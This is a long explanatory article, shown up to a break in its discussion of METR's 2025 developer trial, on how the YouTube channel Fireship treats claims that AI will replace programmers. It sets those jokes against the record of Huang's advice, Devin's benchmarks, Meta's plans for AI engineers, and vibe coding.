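# Fireship on claims that AI will replace programmers

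## What Fireship is and how to read its jokes about programmers' jobs

Fireship is a YouTube channel that covers programming and technology news in videos a few minutes long, each a tutorial or news story told with fast narration, memes and sarcasm. Jeff Delaney, a programmer and app consultant, founded it in 2017. It now has about 4.3 million subscribers and 760 million views, according to Electrify, a company that invests in established YouTube channels. Fireship has covered AI heavily since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and one of its running jokes is that the viewer, presumably a programmer, will soon be out of work. It isn't always clear how much of this the people behind the channel mean.

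### From Firebase tutorials to a hired team

Delaney came to video through consulting. According to *Fireship.io*, Patterson's summary of a podcast interview with Delaney, he was building client projects with Angular, Google's framework for web interfaces, and Firebase, Google's ready-made back end for apps. He noticed a lack of tutorials on the pair, so he made some. The channel was first called Angular Firebase. Video descriptions indexed by LunarCrush, a social media analytics site, still link to angularfirebase.com in November 2018 and to fireship.io from January 2019. The new name let Delaney cover more than two Google products. At the time of the interview he had nearly 275,000 subscribers, and some viewers already found his pace too fast.

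His best-known tutorials are the "100 Seconds" videos, which each introduce one language or tool, though several run well over two minutes. *How Fireship became YouTube's favorite programmer*, a newsletter profile from Engineer's Codex, calls these videos "evergreen". They gather views for years because languages like C and Java don't go out of date in a week. The channel's news series, The Code Report, covers the day's events. Delaney introduced it as "a new series where I bring you breaking news every programmer should know" when he launched it on February 1, 2022. The first story was about a student who tracked Elon Musk's private jet. Episodes last about four minutes; a typical one from July 2025, *Grok 4 pushes humanity closer to AGI… but there's a problem*, runs 3:54. Most of the channel's commentary on AI and jobs is in this series.

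Delaney no longer makes the channel alone. Electrify says it invested in Fireship in 2024, in partnership with him, and that its work since then has included "strengthening the team." It does not disclose the size of its stake. In a mid-2024 job advertisement, *Freelance Scriptwriter/ Researcher, Fireship*, Electrify said it usually buys between 50% and 100% of a creator's business. It also asked there for scripts that someone could easily read as a voice-over. Electrify also sought a news editor who would write scripts "together with the creator" and could replicate the channel's "unique, quirky, and humorous tone and style." In another advertisement, *Video Editor (Freelancer), Fireship*, it described editors as working with "creators and scriptwriters."

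None of these advertisements names the narrator, so it is unclear from them who reads the scripts today. They do make it less certain whose opinion "I" expresses. In a 2022 video, "I" almost certainly means Delaney, but a hired writer may have drafted the sentence in a 2025 video, so it is safer to attribute the opinion there to Fireship than to its founder.

### Three claims inside one joke

People who say that AI will replace programmers may mean that AI will write most code (the code-writing claim), that companies will employ fewer programmers (the hiring claim), or that beginners should not learn to code (the learning claim). Fireship's jokes often mix these claims, and so do the executives it jokes about. Nvidia's Jensen Huang was talking about learning when he advised against pushing children into programming, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was talking mostly about code-writing when he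 predicted AI engineers. The replacement claim, that AI will remove most paid work for programmers, is an extreme form of the hiring claim. A company that goes from ten programmers to nine fits the hiring claim but falls far short of the replacement claim.

A made-up company shows why the code-writing claim doesn't settle the other two. Ten programmers finish 100 features a year, so each feature takes a tenth of a programmer-year. They spend half their time writing code and the other half working out what customers want, reading existing code, testing, and repairing what broke. An AI then does 90% of the writing without using anyone's time. Writing falls from 0.05 to 0.005 programmer-years per feature and the other work still takes 0.05, so each feature now takes 0.055.

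The number of programmers the company needs is the number of features it wants multiplied by the programmer time each feature takes. If it still wants 100 features, it needs five and a half programmers. If it wants more because each one now takes less work, it needs ten programmers for 182 features, the same as before, and almost fourteen for 250. AI writes nine-tenths of the code in all of these cases. If reviewing the AI's code adds 0.02 of a programmer-year per feature, the company needs ten programmers at about 133 features instead of 182.

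This example is weak because it assumes that the half of the job that isn't writing code stays fixed. Coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input, also do some of the testing and repair. If they cut that half by 90% too, a feature takes 0.01 of a programmer-year, and the company would have to want 1,000 features a year to keep its ten people. So hiring depends on how much of the non-writing work AI absorbs and how much more software people will buy when it gets cheaper. The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure either of these.

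The claim about learning is also separate. Suppose the company shrinks from ten programmers to six because one leaves each year and it hires nobody for four years. It then goes back to hiring one person a year. That is bad news for this year's graduates but may mean little to someone starting a four-year degree. The company could instead keep all ten veterans and never hire another beginner, because AI now does the small tasks on which beginners used to learn. Headcount would then hold steady, but the claim about learning would look stronger, at least for people who want a job at that company.

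### Telling a joke from a stated view

Fireship's humor relies on deadpan delivery. The narrator describes a disaster and gives a software tip in the same tone, and no presenter appears on screen, so viewers have no facial expressions to help them spot the jokes. Engineer's Codex describes the humor as sarcastic and often self-deprecating, with many jokes that only people with some programming experience will catch.

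A September 2024 short on "rubber duck" debugging, the practice of explaining broken code aloud to a toy, is a small example of how Fireship mixes jokes with advice. In its description, it is three in the morning, your code is in pieces, "you have no idea where your kids are," and writing your own operating system kernel is starting to look like a mistake. The despair is a joke, but the advice that follows is sincere. The description explains what to do with the duck, line by line, and calls talking through one's reasoning "weirdly effective."

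Fireship's titles exaggerate more than the text beneath them, and "killer" in a title means roughly "competitor." "AWS just released its Cursor killer," from July 2025, is about Kiro, Amazon's AI code editor. In the description, Fireship asks whether Kiro can persuade developers to switch from Cursor and other rivals. "TikTok just released its React Native killer," from March 2025, is a first look at a new app framework and a comparison with existing ones.

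A workable rule is to take the exaggeration out of a line and look at what remains. The line counts as a stated view if what remains is a claim someone could check or advice a viewer could follow, and the rest of the video supports it. If all that remains is the news that a product exists, the line is a joke. A title alone never counts as a stated view, and a prediction that the narrator only reports should be attributed to whoever made it.

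One description from July 2025 contains both kinds. The video is about Soham Parekh, who became notorious for holding several remote jobs at once. The description opens with the remark that hiring of programmers has for years been "stuck in feast or famine." This counts as a stated view about hiring, though it doesn't mention AI, because anyone can check it against hiring data and it sets up the whole story. The next remark is that one man has found an exploit to give himself a "multithreaded concurrent career," which is programming slang for having more than one job.

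The joke that sounds most like a forecast is harder to read. In the description of its May 2025 video on Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference, Fireship promises new coding agents "to make you obsolete." Without those four words, the only claim left is that Google has presented some coding agents. Fireship gives no date and doesn't explain how the agents would push anyone out of work. Most of the joke is that the phrase puts the customer's ruin where an advertisement would name the benefit to the customer. Fireship also wasn't behaving that month like a business that expected its audience to leave the trade. On May 5 it had promoted react.gg, a course that teaches programmers to build apps with React, a library for web interfaces.

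By the rule, the line is a joke, and it would be a mistake to cite it as Fireship predicting the end of programming jobs. At most, it supports a mild version of the code-writing claim, that agents now write code worth a programmer's attention. This reading is based only on the description, and it would have to change if Fireship argued in the narration, with reasons, that the agents would eliminate programmers' jobs.

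The rule helps in deciding what a line can fairly be quoted for, but it is little help in judging what the writers feel. Gallows humor usually has some real fear in it, and people who keep returning to the same joke probably don't think the subject is silly. So a joke that fails the test isn't evidence that Fireship believes the opposite.

### Who pays for the videos

Fireship sells programming courses. The catalogue on its website covers subjects including React, TypeScript, Linux and Git, and most entries carry the tag "pro," the name of the paid membership. The site's sales pitch opens with "You can't learn to code by watching videos," which is a joke, since Fireship is a video channel, and also an argument for buying something more. Fireship lets people start every course for free and charges for the upgrade. If beginners decided that learning to code was pointless, the business would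 lose its future customers.

Through 2025, the video descriptions regularly included an offer of 25% off PRO access. Several descriptions from January 2026 instead have a link to fireship.dev, billed as "Brain food for developers." The descriptions don't include a reason for the change.

On the other side, makers of AI coding tools have an interest in the channel. Fireship promoted one such tool, DevGPT, as early as September 2023, and by 2025 these companies were regular sponsors: CodeRabbit, which reviews code, in March; Augment in April; Warp in August; and Blitzy, Traycer and JetBrains, for its agent Junie, in October. Nvidia very likely paid for a July 2024 video on Nvidia NIM, software for running AI models, because the description opens with an Nvidia link where the sponsor's link usually goes. The video offers to show viewers how to build "a futuristic workforce of AI agents." The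 promotions sometimes conflict with the videos they accompany. The description of "OpenAI just made your entire tech stack obsolete," from October 2025, begins with an invitation to try Junie.

Sponsors that sell coding tools to programmers need programmers as customers. They benefit most if the code-writing claim is true and the replacement claim is false, with AI producing most of the code and millions of people still earning enough from software to pay for the tools. CodeRabbit even profits from doubts about AI, and its September 2025 promotion offered to "catch all your AI slop code." It would therefore be too simple to conclude that course sales push Fireship to reassure programmers while sponsors push it to frighten them.

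The pressure toward alarm comes more from the audience, because viewers click on big AI news. Engineer's Codex reports that the channel's growth surged with ChatGPT, reaching 16.9 million views in March 2023, the month GPT-4 came out, and more than 20 million that December. A channel with these incomes has good reason to put the threat in the title and something more comforting in the video, though a writer who simply enjoys dramatic titles would probably do the same. Electrify has a smaller incentive of its own, since it also invested in The Rundown, an AI newsletter business, in 2026.

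None of this shows that a sponsor has changed a script. Delaney said in a July 2021 description that he had worked with the database company MongoDB to prioritize a video but had kept "full creative control." Still, a reassuring line about the value of learning to code deserves the same skepticism as a frightening title, because Fireship earns money from both.

### Career advice before ChatGPT

On January 20, 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, Fireship published the video "How to Land a 100K/yr Tech Job." In the description, Fireship promises proven strategies for making a "personal brand more appealing to employers," especially for self-taught developers, and links to an article on the Great Resignation, the wave of Americans then quitting their jobs. The best written source for the video's content is Farooq's *10 Strategies To Land 100K/year Tech Job*, which appears to be a reworded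 copy of the narration. It can therefore be used as a guide to the video's advice, but not to Fireship's exact words.

The job market was probably stronger than ever because many industries were short of talent. However, shares in technology companies such as Twilio and Cloudflare had fallen by half from the previous year's highs, and investors were pulling money out of unprofitable firms. The advice was that this was a short-term worry, but that technology looked like one of the safest places to work over the long run.

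It acknowledged that getting into programming was hard. Its example was Lambda School, a coding boot camp that charged $22,000 and promised a 110% refund to graduates who failed to find a job paying $50,000. To qualify, a graduate had to apply for ten jobs a week for a year, a total of 520 unsuccessful applications. Pay also varied by location. In a 2021 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, the median salary for engineers was about $130,000 in the United States and well below $100,000 across all respondents.

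Most of the ten strategies concern visibility. They include posting on Twitter every day, building a network on LinkedIn, going to local meetups, finding a mentor and learning what a company values before the interview. Two strategies involve writing code. A beginner can contribute steadily to open-source projects on GitHub, the site where programmers share their work, starting with typos in documentation if necessary. A beginner can also spend three to six months building a single app so impressive that an engineering manager can't ignore it. If the app is good enough to charge for, the beginner might create their own job as an indie hacker, a programmer who builds and sells small products more or less alone.

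The obstacles are rejection, geography and a falling stock market, and AI is not among them. The learning claim would have made no sense to the intended viewer, for whom learning to code was the way out of a job at Taco Bell. But the two strategies about code both assume that working software is hard to produce. A long record of GitHub contributions and a dazzling app impressed employers in 2022 because a beginner needed months of effort to produce them. This part of the advice is the most vulnerable to a tool that writes code on request.

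## 2023 and 2024: ChatGPT, Jensen Huang's advice and Devin

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write code on request, on November 30, 2022. Fireship kept teaching beginners, and five weeks later it published "How to ACTUALLY learn to code," a set of roadmaps for "aspiring software engineers." Its description, which LunarCrush indexes, links to the 2022 video on landing a $100,000 job.

### A tutorial and a satire

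On April 5, 2023, three weeks after GPT-4 came out, Fireship published "Masterclass: AI-driven Development for Programmers," which teaches viewers to build a React app in TypeScript, a stricter version of JavaScript, by prompting an AI. Fireship opens the description by stating that tools like ChatGPT and GPT-4 "are changing the way programmers write code." This is a stated view, and a mild form of the code-writing claim. Fireship also links to React's documentation next to ChatGPT, so it apparently expected viewers to keep looking things up.

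The tutorial's topics included whether ChatGPT can build full apps and whether AI will replace programmers, according to *Masterclass*, AIPressRoom's garbled repost of the description. Fireship's answers are undocumented. Since the video is about coding faster with AI, it probably doesn't end by telling programmers to quit, but that is a guess from the format.

The satire "A Day in the Life of a Proompt Engineer" followed on May 9. It parodies the videos in which tech workers film their pleasant routines. TopView's *A Day in the Life of a Proompt Engineer*, a summary that appears to be machine-written, gives the plot. Jeff, who is 25 and shares Delaney's first name, earns $369,000 in San Francisco by writing prompts. His list for the day includes seven web apps, 22 JavaScript frameworks and an operating system kernel. He builds the first web app in about four minutes, using separate AIs for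 the design, code and text, and an accounting AI bills the client $70,000. At lunch he notices a tent city of former software engineers and uses his augmented-reality glasses to erase it from view. Then his company lays him off because AI can now do his job too.

Fireship tagged the video as humor, but its joke about the hiring claim is fairly sharp. In the video, one programmer with AI does the work of many, the others end up living in tents, and then AI takes over the prompting too.

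The $70,000 invoice is the weak point in the plot, because if anyone with the same tools could build the app in four minutes, competitors would undercut Jeff and the price would collapse. The satire also leaves out the customers who could never have paid $70,000 but would buy a cheap app. The tutorial and the satire have found audiences of similar size, with 1.3 million and 1.5 million engagements respectively, according to LunarCrush.

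### Jensen Huang's advice in Dubai

The best-known claim that people no longer need to learn to code came from Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia, whose chips run much of the world's AI. At the World Government Summit in Dubai in February 2024, Huang was asked what people should learn and how they should educate their children. *Nvidia CEO Says Kids Shouldn't Learn To Code*, a Slashdot post by theodp, quotes the start of his answer. Huang said that for 10 or 15 years, "almost everybody who sits on a stage like this" had called it vital for children to learn computing. He took nearly the opposite view, that the industry should make computers that people can instruct in ordinary language, so that nobody has to program.

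The rest of Huang's answer, which both headlines leave out, was about what to learn instead. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says kids shouldn't learn to code*, he suggested that people could focus on more valuable expertise in fields like biology, education, manufacturing or farming. People who know such a field well could now get a computer to do what they want without a programmer. Huang also called for training everyone to use the technology this way.

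They also overstate Huang's claim. He argued that programming was no longer a vital skill for everyone, which is weaker than saying that children shouldn't learn it. Most people don't need to learn accounting either, but that isn't advice against becoming an accountant.

Even the weaker claim depends on whether people can check software they can't read. Suppose a farmer asks an AI for a program that waters a field when the soil is dry. The farmer knows better than most programmers how dry is too dry. But if the program misreads the sensor, the farmer may find out only when the field floods, while a programmer might have caught the error in the code. Huang's advice works best where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see, or where the AI rarely makes them.

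A month later, at Nvidia's GTC conference in San Jose, a journalist asked Huang about the "death of coding." Huang answered that people "ought to learn all kinds of skills" and compared coding to skills such as juggling. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO says don't give up learning new skills* calls this a clarification but adds that not much had changed. That seems right, since Huang didn't object to people learning to code but still didn't think everyone had to.

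By 2026 Huang was arguing with other executives. He complained that overconfident CEOs were issuing apocalyptic warnings about AI and jobs, and said such warnings can create shortages of critical workers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*). In July, at an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator, he argued that AI will eliminate tasks but not jobs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*).

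Strictly speaking, Huang's positions are compatible, since one is about learning and the other about hiring. But the complaint about shortages applies to the Dubai speech as well. If frightening predictions put young people off a profession, a famous chip executive saying that its central skill is no longer vital presumably does too. Both messages also benefit Nvidia, which sells more chips if companies hand their coding to AI and if the public doesn't turn against AI over lost jobs.

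There is no documented Fireship reply to the Dubai remarks. LunarCrush lists six of the channel's videos from February 12 to 28, 2024, on cloud computing, the code editor Zed, the app tool Expo, JavaScript variables, React and a Nintendo lawsuit. The most relevant item is a link under the Zed video to Magic, a startup building an AI "coworker" for programmers. But the list is partial and also lacks the Devin video from the following month, so it could easily be missing a reply.

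### Devin and the joke about it

On March 12, 2024, the startup Cognition announced Devin as "the first AI software engineer." Devin was an early coding agent that worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with a command line, a code editor and a web browser.

Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, pitched Devin as a "tireless, skilled teammate" that would free engineers for more interesting problems. This is a code-writing claim. The label "AI software engineer" also hints at the hiring claim, because an engineer is someone a company hires. Cognition announced a $21 million funding round at the same time. That week, the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer asked in the headline of *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs* whether Devin was a marketing stunt.

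Fireship's video on the launch is remembered as "AI just officially took our jobs… I hate you Devin." Clip.Africa's *introducing devin*, a page of video listings, confirms the title and gives a length of 4:14, which is typical of The Code Report, but it doesn't name the channel. The only news in the title is that Devin exists, and the rest is joking exaggeration. Devin had not "officially" taken anyone's job, and "I hate you" treats a software product like an annoying new colleague.

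There is no documented transcript or description of the video, so Fireship's assessment of Devin is unknown. Its title was typical of the coverage, as other titles on the same page include "software engineering is dead!!!!" and "world's first agi agent shocks the entire industry!"

### What Devin could do in 2024

The strongest evidence for the alarm was a score on SWE-bench, which tests whether an AI can resolve real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from open-source projects on GitHub. Cognition (2024) announced that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the issues without help, about seven times the previous unassisted best of 1.96%. The previous best with help was 4.80%, and Devin still failed on roughly six out of seven issues.

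People reacted to the first of these facts more than the second. *On Devin*, a round-up of reactions, quotes Aravind Srinivas, the CEO of the AI search company Perplexity, as saying that Devin's was the first agent demo that seemed to reach human level and work reliably. Patrick Collison, the cofounder of the payments company Stripe, called Devin "very impressive in practice," according to LeadDev, and said that the examples in Cognition's video weren't just cherry-picked. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who had early access, found that Devin could plan, research, code and debug on its own, but was slow and often broke, according to Marketing AI Institute. His account fits the score much better than Srinivas's description of Devin as reliable.

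By a rough calculation, an agent that resolves 14% of issues is of little use to an employer. Suppose a programmer needs two hours to resolve an issue and 20 minutes to review an agent's attempt at one. A hundred issues take 200 hours by hand. With the agent, the programmer spends 33 hours reviewing all the attempts and 172 hours redoing the 86 failures, for a total of 205 hours, slightly more than without it. At that success rate, the agent saves time only if a review takes less than 14% as long as doing the work, or about 17 minutes here. An agent that resolved half of the issues would cut the total to about 133 hours.

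The calculation slightly understates Devin's usefulness, because automated tests can reject some bad attempts before anyone reads them, and a failed attempt may contain something useful. But it may also underestimate the work of reviewing. One commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, found that reviewing bad code could be harder than writing one's own.

Cognition also said that Devin had completed "real jobs on Upwork," a site where clients hire freelancers. This claim was more relevant to the question of jobs than a benchmark of whether an AI can fix code, because a paid job would show that a customer had accepted the AI's work in place of a person's. A critic soon disputed the claim in a video. According to another commenter in the Hacker News thread, the critic accused Cognition of lying about Devin completing and getting paid for Upwork jobs, and called "AI software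 engineer" a huge exaggeration at best, but did not call Devin useless.

This account is secondhand and hostile, so it can't settle whether Cognition lied. But on April 18, five weeks after the launch, Orosz used the headline "Devin reversing ambitious claims" in *The Pulse #90*. At the very least, the Upwork demonstration was poor evidence that Devin could replace a freelancer.

The most useful test came later and was small. Answer.AI, an AI research company, reported in January 2025 that it had given Devin 20 tasks, of which 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. The 15% success rate is close to the SWE-bench score mostly by luck, because the tasks were different and, with only 20 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. Even 36% is far too low for an unsupervised employee.

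Taken literally, Fireship's title was therefore wrong about 2024, but it was more reasonable as a worry about the future. A sevenfold improvement on a hard test mattered much more to someone about to start a four-year degree than to someone with a programming job that spring. Coding agents have since become far more capable than Devin was.

### Claude's computer use in October 2024

Fireship's other coverage in 2024 was calmer than the Devin title. In July it linked to one of its earlier videos as "Recent AI failures," and in August it linked to the same video as "Linear Algebra Fails," a dig at the mathematics behind AI. In September it took a first look at v0, an AI tool for building web interfaces, under the title "Front-end web development is changing quickly."

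Fireship returned to alarmed titles on October 23 with "Claude has taken control of my computer." The day before, Anthropic had released an upgraded Claude model and a feature called computer use. In the video's description, Fireship explains that the feature lets AI perform actions on a computer "just like a human."

Willison (2024) explains in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that developers had to provide the computer Claude operated, since Anthropic didn't supply one. They sent the model a task along with a screenshot, and Claude replied with an action, such as a click or some typing. The developer's program carried out the action and sent back a new screenshot.

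If "just like a human" was meant to describe how well Claude used a computer, it was more generous than Anthropic's own description of computer use as "slow and often error-prone." Claude couldn't yet drag or zoom, and because it saw the screen as a series of still images, it could miss anything that appeared only briefly.

Fireship doesn't mention jobs in the description, but computer use is relevant to them in a way that Devin's benchmark score was not. Devin worked with a programmer's tools, while computer use was meant for any software a person can operate, including the app a programmer has just built. Clicking through an app to see whether it works is part of the job that remains when AI writes the code. In October 2024 Claude could attempt this, but it was too slow and made too many errors for a company to rely on it.

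## 2025: Mark Zuckerberg's prediction and vibe coding

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and its competitors would probably have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" that year. *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the AI would be very expensive to run at first and then get more efficient. Over time, he said, "AI engineers instead of people engineers" would build a lot of the code in Meta's apps.

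A mid-level engineer can finish a defined piece of work without much supervision, so Zuckerberg was predicting more than that AI would write code. But he gave a date only for the AI's arrival. He didn't say when it would write much of Meta's code or how many people Meta would then employ. ITPro's *A sign of things to come in software development* took the remark as a hint that Meta could start replacing engineers in 2025, and the phrase "instead of people engineers" can be read that way. ITPro also quotes him as predicting that people would be "freed up to do kinda crazy things," though he didn't say whether they would still work for Meta.

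He soon offered other versions. On Meta's earnings call at the end of January, in remarks that Fortune (2025) published, he said he expected 2025 to be the year when "it becomes possible to build" such an agent, a lower bar than having one at work. In April he predicted that AI would write most of Meta's code within 12 to 18 months. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* accused him of moving the goalposts. The accusation is only partly fair, because AI can write most of a company's code without being able to do an engineer's job. The January version was hard to prove wrong, because there is no agreed test for "a sort of mid-level engineer".

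### What happened at Meta

In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Susan Li, the finance chief, reported that output per human engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, with a big jump in the last quarter. Among the heaviest users of AI coding tools, it had risen 80%. A 30% gain matches the output of three extra engineers for every ten, but it didn't give managers three more people who could run a project on their own. Meta also ended the year with 6% more employees, for a total of about 78,800. Li didn't explain how Meta measures output. If it counts code changes, the figure partly reflects how easily AI produces them.

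In 2026 Meta's executives tried to go further, as Reuters reported in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). At a retreat in Hawaii in January, they devised Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, in which agents would take over much of the daily work and small groups of employees would oversee them. They explored cutting many teams by as much as 60% and planned two waves of restructuring. On the night of May 19, hours before the first wave of layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta still laid off 10% of its staff the next day, roughly 8,000 people according to SmarterArticles' *220 Per Cent More Code* (2026).

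Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*, attributes the reversal to agents that underdelivered. Reuters reports that internal data did suggest the agents weren't producing the hoped-for productivity gains, but also that employees were in open revolt and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending on AI. Meanwhile, code changes to Meta's internal platforms had risen by 220%, according to internal posts cited by SmarterArticles.

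At a company meeting in July, Zuckerberg conceded that the progress of agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected." *Zuckerberg ‘Admits’ Meta’s Layoffs Were Ineffective* (Marneedi, 2026) quotes the remark from a Reuters report. He added that executives had been "super optimistic" about tools like Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the planning began. But that summer he still presented faster software development as an early return on Meta's AI spending, according to Channel Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Says AI Is Accelerating Software Development at Meta*.

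So Zuckerberg was too early about the AI engineer but more accurate about code. Meta still laid off thousands of people under a plan that assumed agents would take over work they couldn't yet do, although the cost of its AI spending may have been another motive. A year earlier, in *The Post-Developer Era*, the web developer Comeau (2025) had complained that some companies seemed to be hiring less because they believed AI would soon make developers obsolete.

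### Fireship in the first months of 2025

Fireship published a video on the year's technology trends on January 3, sponsored by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. The video came out before the Rogan interview, so it can't be a response to it. The next videos listed on thereflex.nl, a site that collects the channel's descriptions, are about a disastrous app from the speaker company Sonos, the pardon of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the Silk Road drug market, and the Chinese AI model DeepSeek R1. Fireship doesn't mention Zuckerberg's forecast in any of these descriptions, but may have joked about it in the narration.

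The video closest to the subject is "Claude 3.7 Goes Hard For Programmers…," a first look at Claude Code from February. In the description, Fireship praises it as "an impressive new CLI tool for programmers," meaning one that runs from the command line. Fireship presents it as a tool for programmers to use and doesn't suggest that it would replace them. A year later, Claude Code was one of the tools that made Meta's executives optimistic.

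That summer, Fireship released a video about Zuckerberg, "Zuckerberg is Looking Pretty Desperate Right Now." Its description says that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called Meta's expensive attempts to win the AI race desperate. Meta later attributed growth in its pay costs to the technical staff it had hired, particularly AI talent, so it was spending heavily on human engineers in the year Zuckerberg had predicted AI engineers would arrive.

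### The vibe coding video

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and former member of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X on February 2, 2025 (Sarkar and Drosos, *Vibe coding*, 2025). He described a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists." *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on Martin Fowler's software site, uses the term in this strict sense. The user tells an AI what to build, tries the result and asks for changes, but never looks at the code. The entry recommends this mainly for disposable software with few users, because the results often have problems with correctness, security and maintenance. Sarkar and Drosos use the term more loosely for programming mostly by conversation with an AI, which can include reading the code.

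Fireship published "The 'vibe coding' mind virus explained" on March 26. The description calls vibe coding a "craze" and offers to teach viewers to "vibe code properly." The "mind virus" is a joke, but with the offer Fireship states the view that the technique is worth learning and that people can do it badly. The offer fits the looser sense of the term better, since the stricter sense involves forgetting that the code exists, which can hardly be done properly.

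No transcript is available, but two secondary accounts outline the video. Chaindesk's *The "vibe coding" mind virus explained…*, a machine-written summary, lists a flight simulator, a prediction, a failed product and then some advice. Merge Society's *Vibe Coding* (2025), an excitable article that appears to retell the video, has more detail, but its wording isn't Fireship's.

The success story is the flight simulator, a multiplayer browser game. Pieter Levels, a well-known indie hacker, built it with AI and sold advertising space inside it. (Chaindesk credits the game to "Apex Indie," presumably a garbled version of a compliment to Levels.) But Levels had years of experience building and selling software, so the game is poor evidence of what a beginner could do.

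The failed product, a subscription service its maker built with AI, is a better test. It had attracted customers before strangers attacked it. In Merge Society's version of his complaint, the attackers used up his paid access to outside services, bypassed the subscription and created junk entries in his database. Fireship links to a Reddit thread about him under the label "Vibe Coding Failure."

Problems like these usually occur because an app relies too much on the visitor's browser. If the app sends its secret key for an outside service to the browser, anyone can copy the key and run up the owner's bill. If only the web page checks whether a visitor has paid, the visitor can get around the check by sending requests straight to the server. Neither an honest customer nor the owner would notice these problems by clicking through the app.

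The prediction on Chaindesk's list is probably the one Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, had made that month about AI-written code. Merge Society reports it as AI writing all code within 12 months, while a Fortune (2025) article on vibe coding gives three to six months. The dates most likely differ because Amodei gave two, predicting that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in 12.

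Either way, the claim was about writing code, included no figure for jobs, and was premature for the world at large. In February 2026, METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI can do, estimated that Claude Code accounted for about 4% of commits (saved code changes) on GitHub. The share for all AI tools was certainly higher, because Claude Code is one of many and programmers often save AI-written code under their own names, but it was very unlikely to be close to 100%.

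According to both accounts, Fireship advised choosing suitable tools, using version control and working in small steps. Merge Society explains that AI does better with popular tools because it was trained on more examples of them. Version control, usually with a program called Git, keeps earlier copies of the code so programmers can undo a bad change. Small steps, with plenty of context for each, make it easier to tell which request broke something. Fireship also links to its own Git course, which supports the advice on version control and advertises a product.

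This advice is sensible for limiting damage, but all of it helps mainly with errors that somebody has already noticed. A beginner could follow every tip and still launch an app that lets strangers in without paying.

Merge Society also distinguishes coding, which it describes as typing logic into files, from programming, which is solving problems and often means removing code. Fireship may have made this distinction in the video, but it isn't in the description or Chaindesk's summary, so it would be unsafe to attribute it to the channel. The distinction is still useful, because most of the argument over jobs is about programming rather than the coding that forecasts like Amodei's address.

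### Do AI's mistakes keep programmers employed?

The failed product suggests a reassuring argument that programmers remain necessary because AI-written code contains errors that only someone who can program will notice. Fireship may never have put it this way, but Comeau did, three weeks after the video. He compared coding with AI to using cruise control, where the driver still needs a hand on the wheel, and wrote that without knowing how to code he "wouldn't notice the subtle-yet-critical issues." People who couldn't code had told him that their AI projects started well but later became a mess that no further prompting could fix.

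The premise that AI code contains errors was plainly true in 2025, but human code contains errors too. A programmer's job depends on whether the errors the programmer would catch cost more than employing the programmer. They almost certainly do in software that handles payments, but they may not in a flying game.

Anyone can see that a button doesn't work, so the premise that only programmers notice the errors is too strong. But it holds for faults hidden in ordinary use, such as the missing payment check, and for working out why something broke. Willison (2025) quotes a vibe coder on Reddit who complained of still having to pay a developer to look at the code, because "i cant vibe my way through debugging."

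AI tools can also catch some of their own mistakes. In December 2025 Willison described agents that used an existing set of tests to build HTML parsers, which turn the text of a web page into a structure software can use. Each failed test gave the agent something specific to fix, so nobody had to find the error by reading the code.

This worked because somebody had already written tests that specified the right answers. A new subscription service has no such tests. Its owner could ask for one that checks whether the server blocks people who haven't paid, but a beginner may not know to ask. An agent that thought of the test unprompted would remove that need for a programmer as well. So the premise was fairly strong in the spring of 2025, but it gets weaker as agents improve. Comeau expected only incremental progress, and that part of his case has not held up well.

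A different problem with the conclusion is that programmers can be necessary in much smaller numbers. Fortune reported a Silicon Valley CEO's claim that vibe coding lets 10 engineers do the work of 100. If that were true and demand for software stayed the same, 90 of the 100 would lose their jobs, and the argument's premises could all still be true.

The argument is more convincing as a reason to learn programming, since somebody has to be able to check the code. But noticing errors takes practice, and Comeau worried that beginners who accept code unread won't get that practice. He had slipped into the habit himself while building a web page for his new course, and had to spend time cleaning up the result. He also thought AI was an excellent tutor for people who asked it to explain things.

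### Shopify's memo and a man with several jobs

In April, Fireship reported on a memo from Tobi Lütke, the CEO of Shopify, which makes software for online stores. Lütke told teams to show why AI couldn't do a job before asking for more staff. Fireship's opinion of the memo is not documented. The policy puts the hiring claim into practice without firing anyone, because it applies to jobs that don't exist yet. Layoff counts would therefore not include its effects, which would probably be worst for people looking for a first job.

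Fireship discussed hiring again in July, in the video on Soham Parekh's many remote jobs. The "feast or famine" it describes had lasted "several years now," so it began before coding agents were much use. Comeau's main explanations for the weak market, high interest rates and the many good developers whom big companies had laid off, were also not about AI.

### Fireship's October verdict and METR's trials

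By October, Fireship thought AI coding might be overhyped but was useful to experienced developers. The best experiment on the question that year seemed to support the first claim and contradict the second.

METR ran the experiment between February and June 2025. According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, which usually meant the code editor Cursor with a Claude model. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the uncertainty was wide, from 2% to 39% longer.

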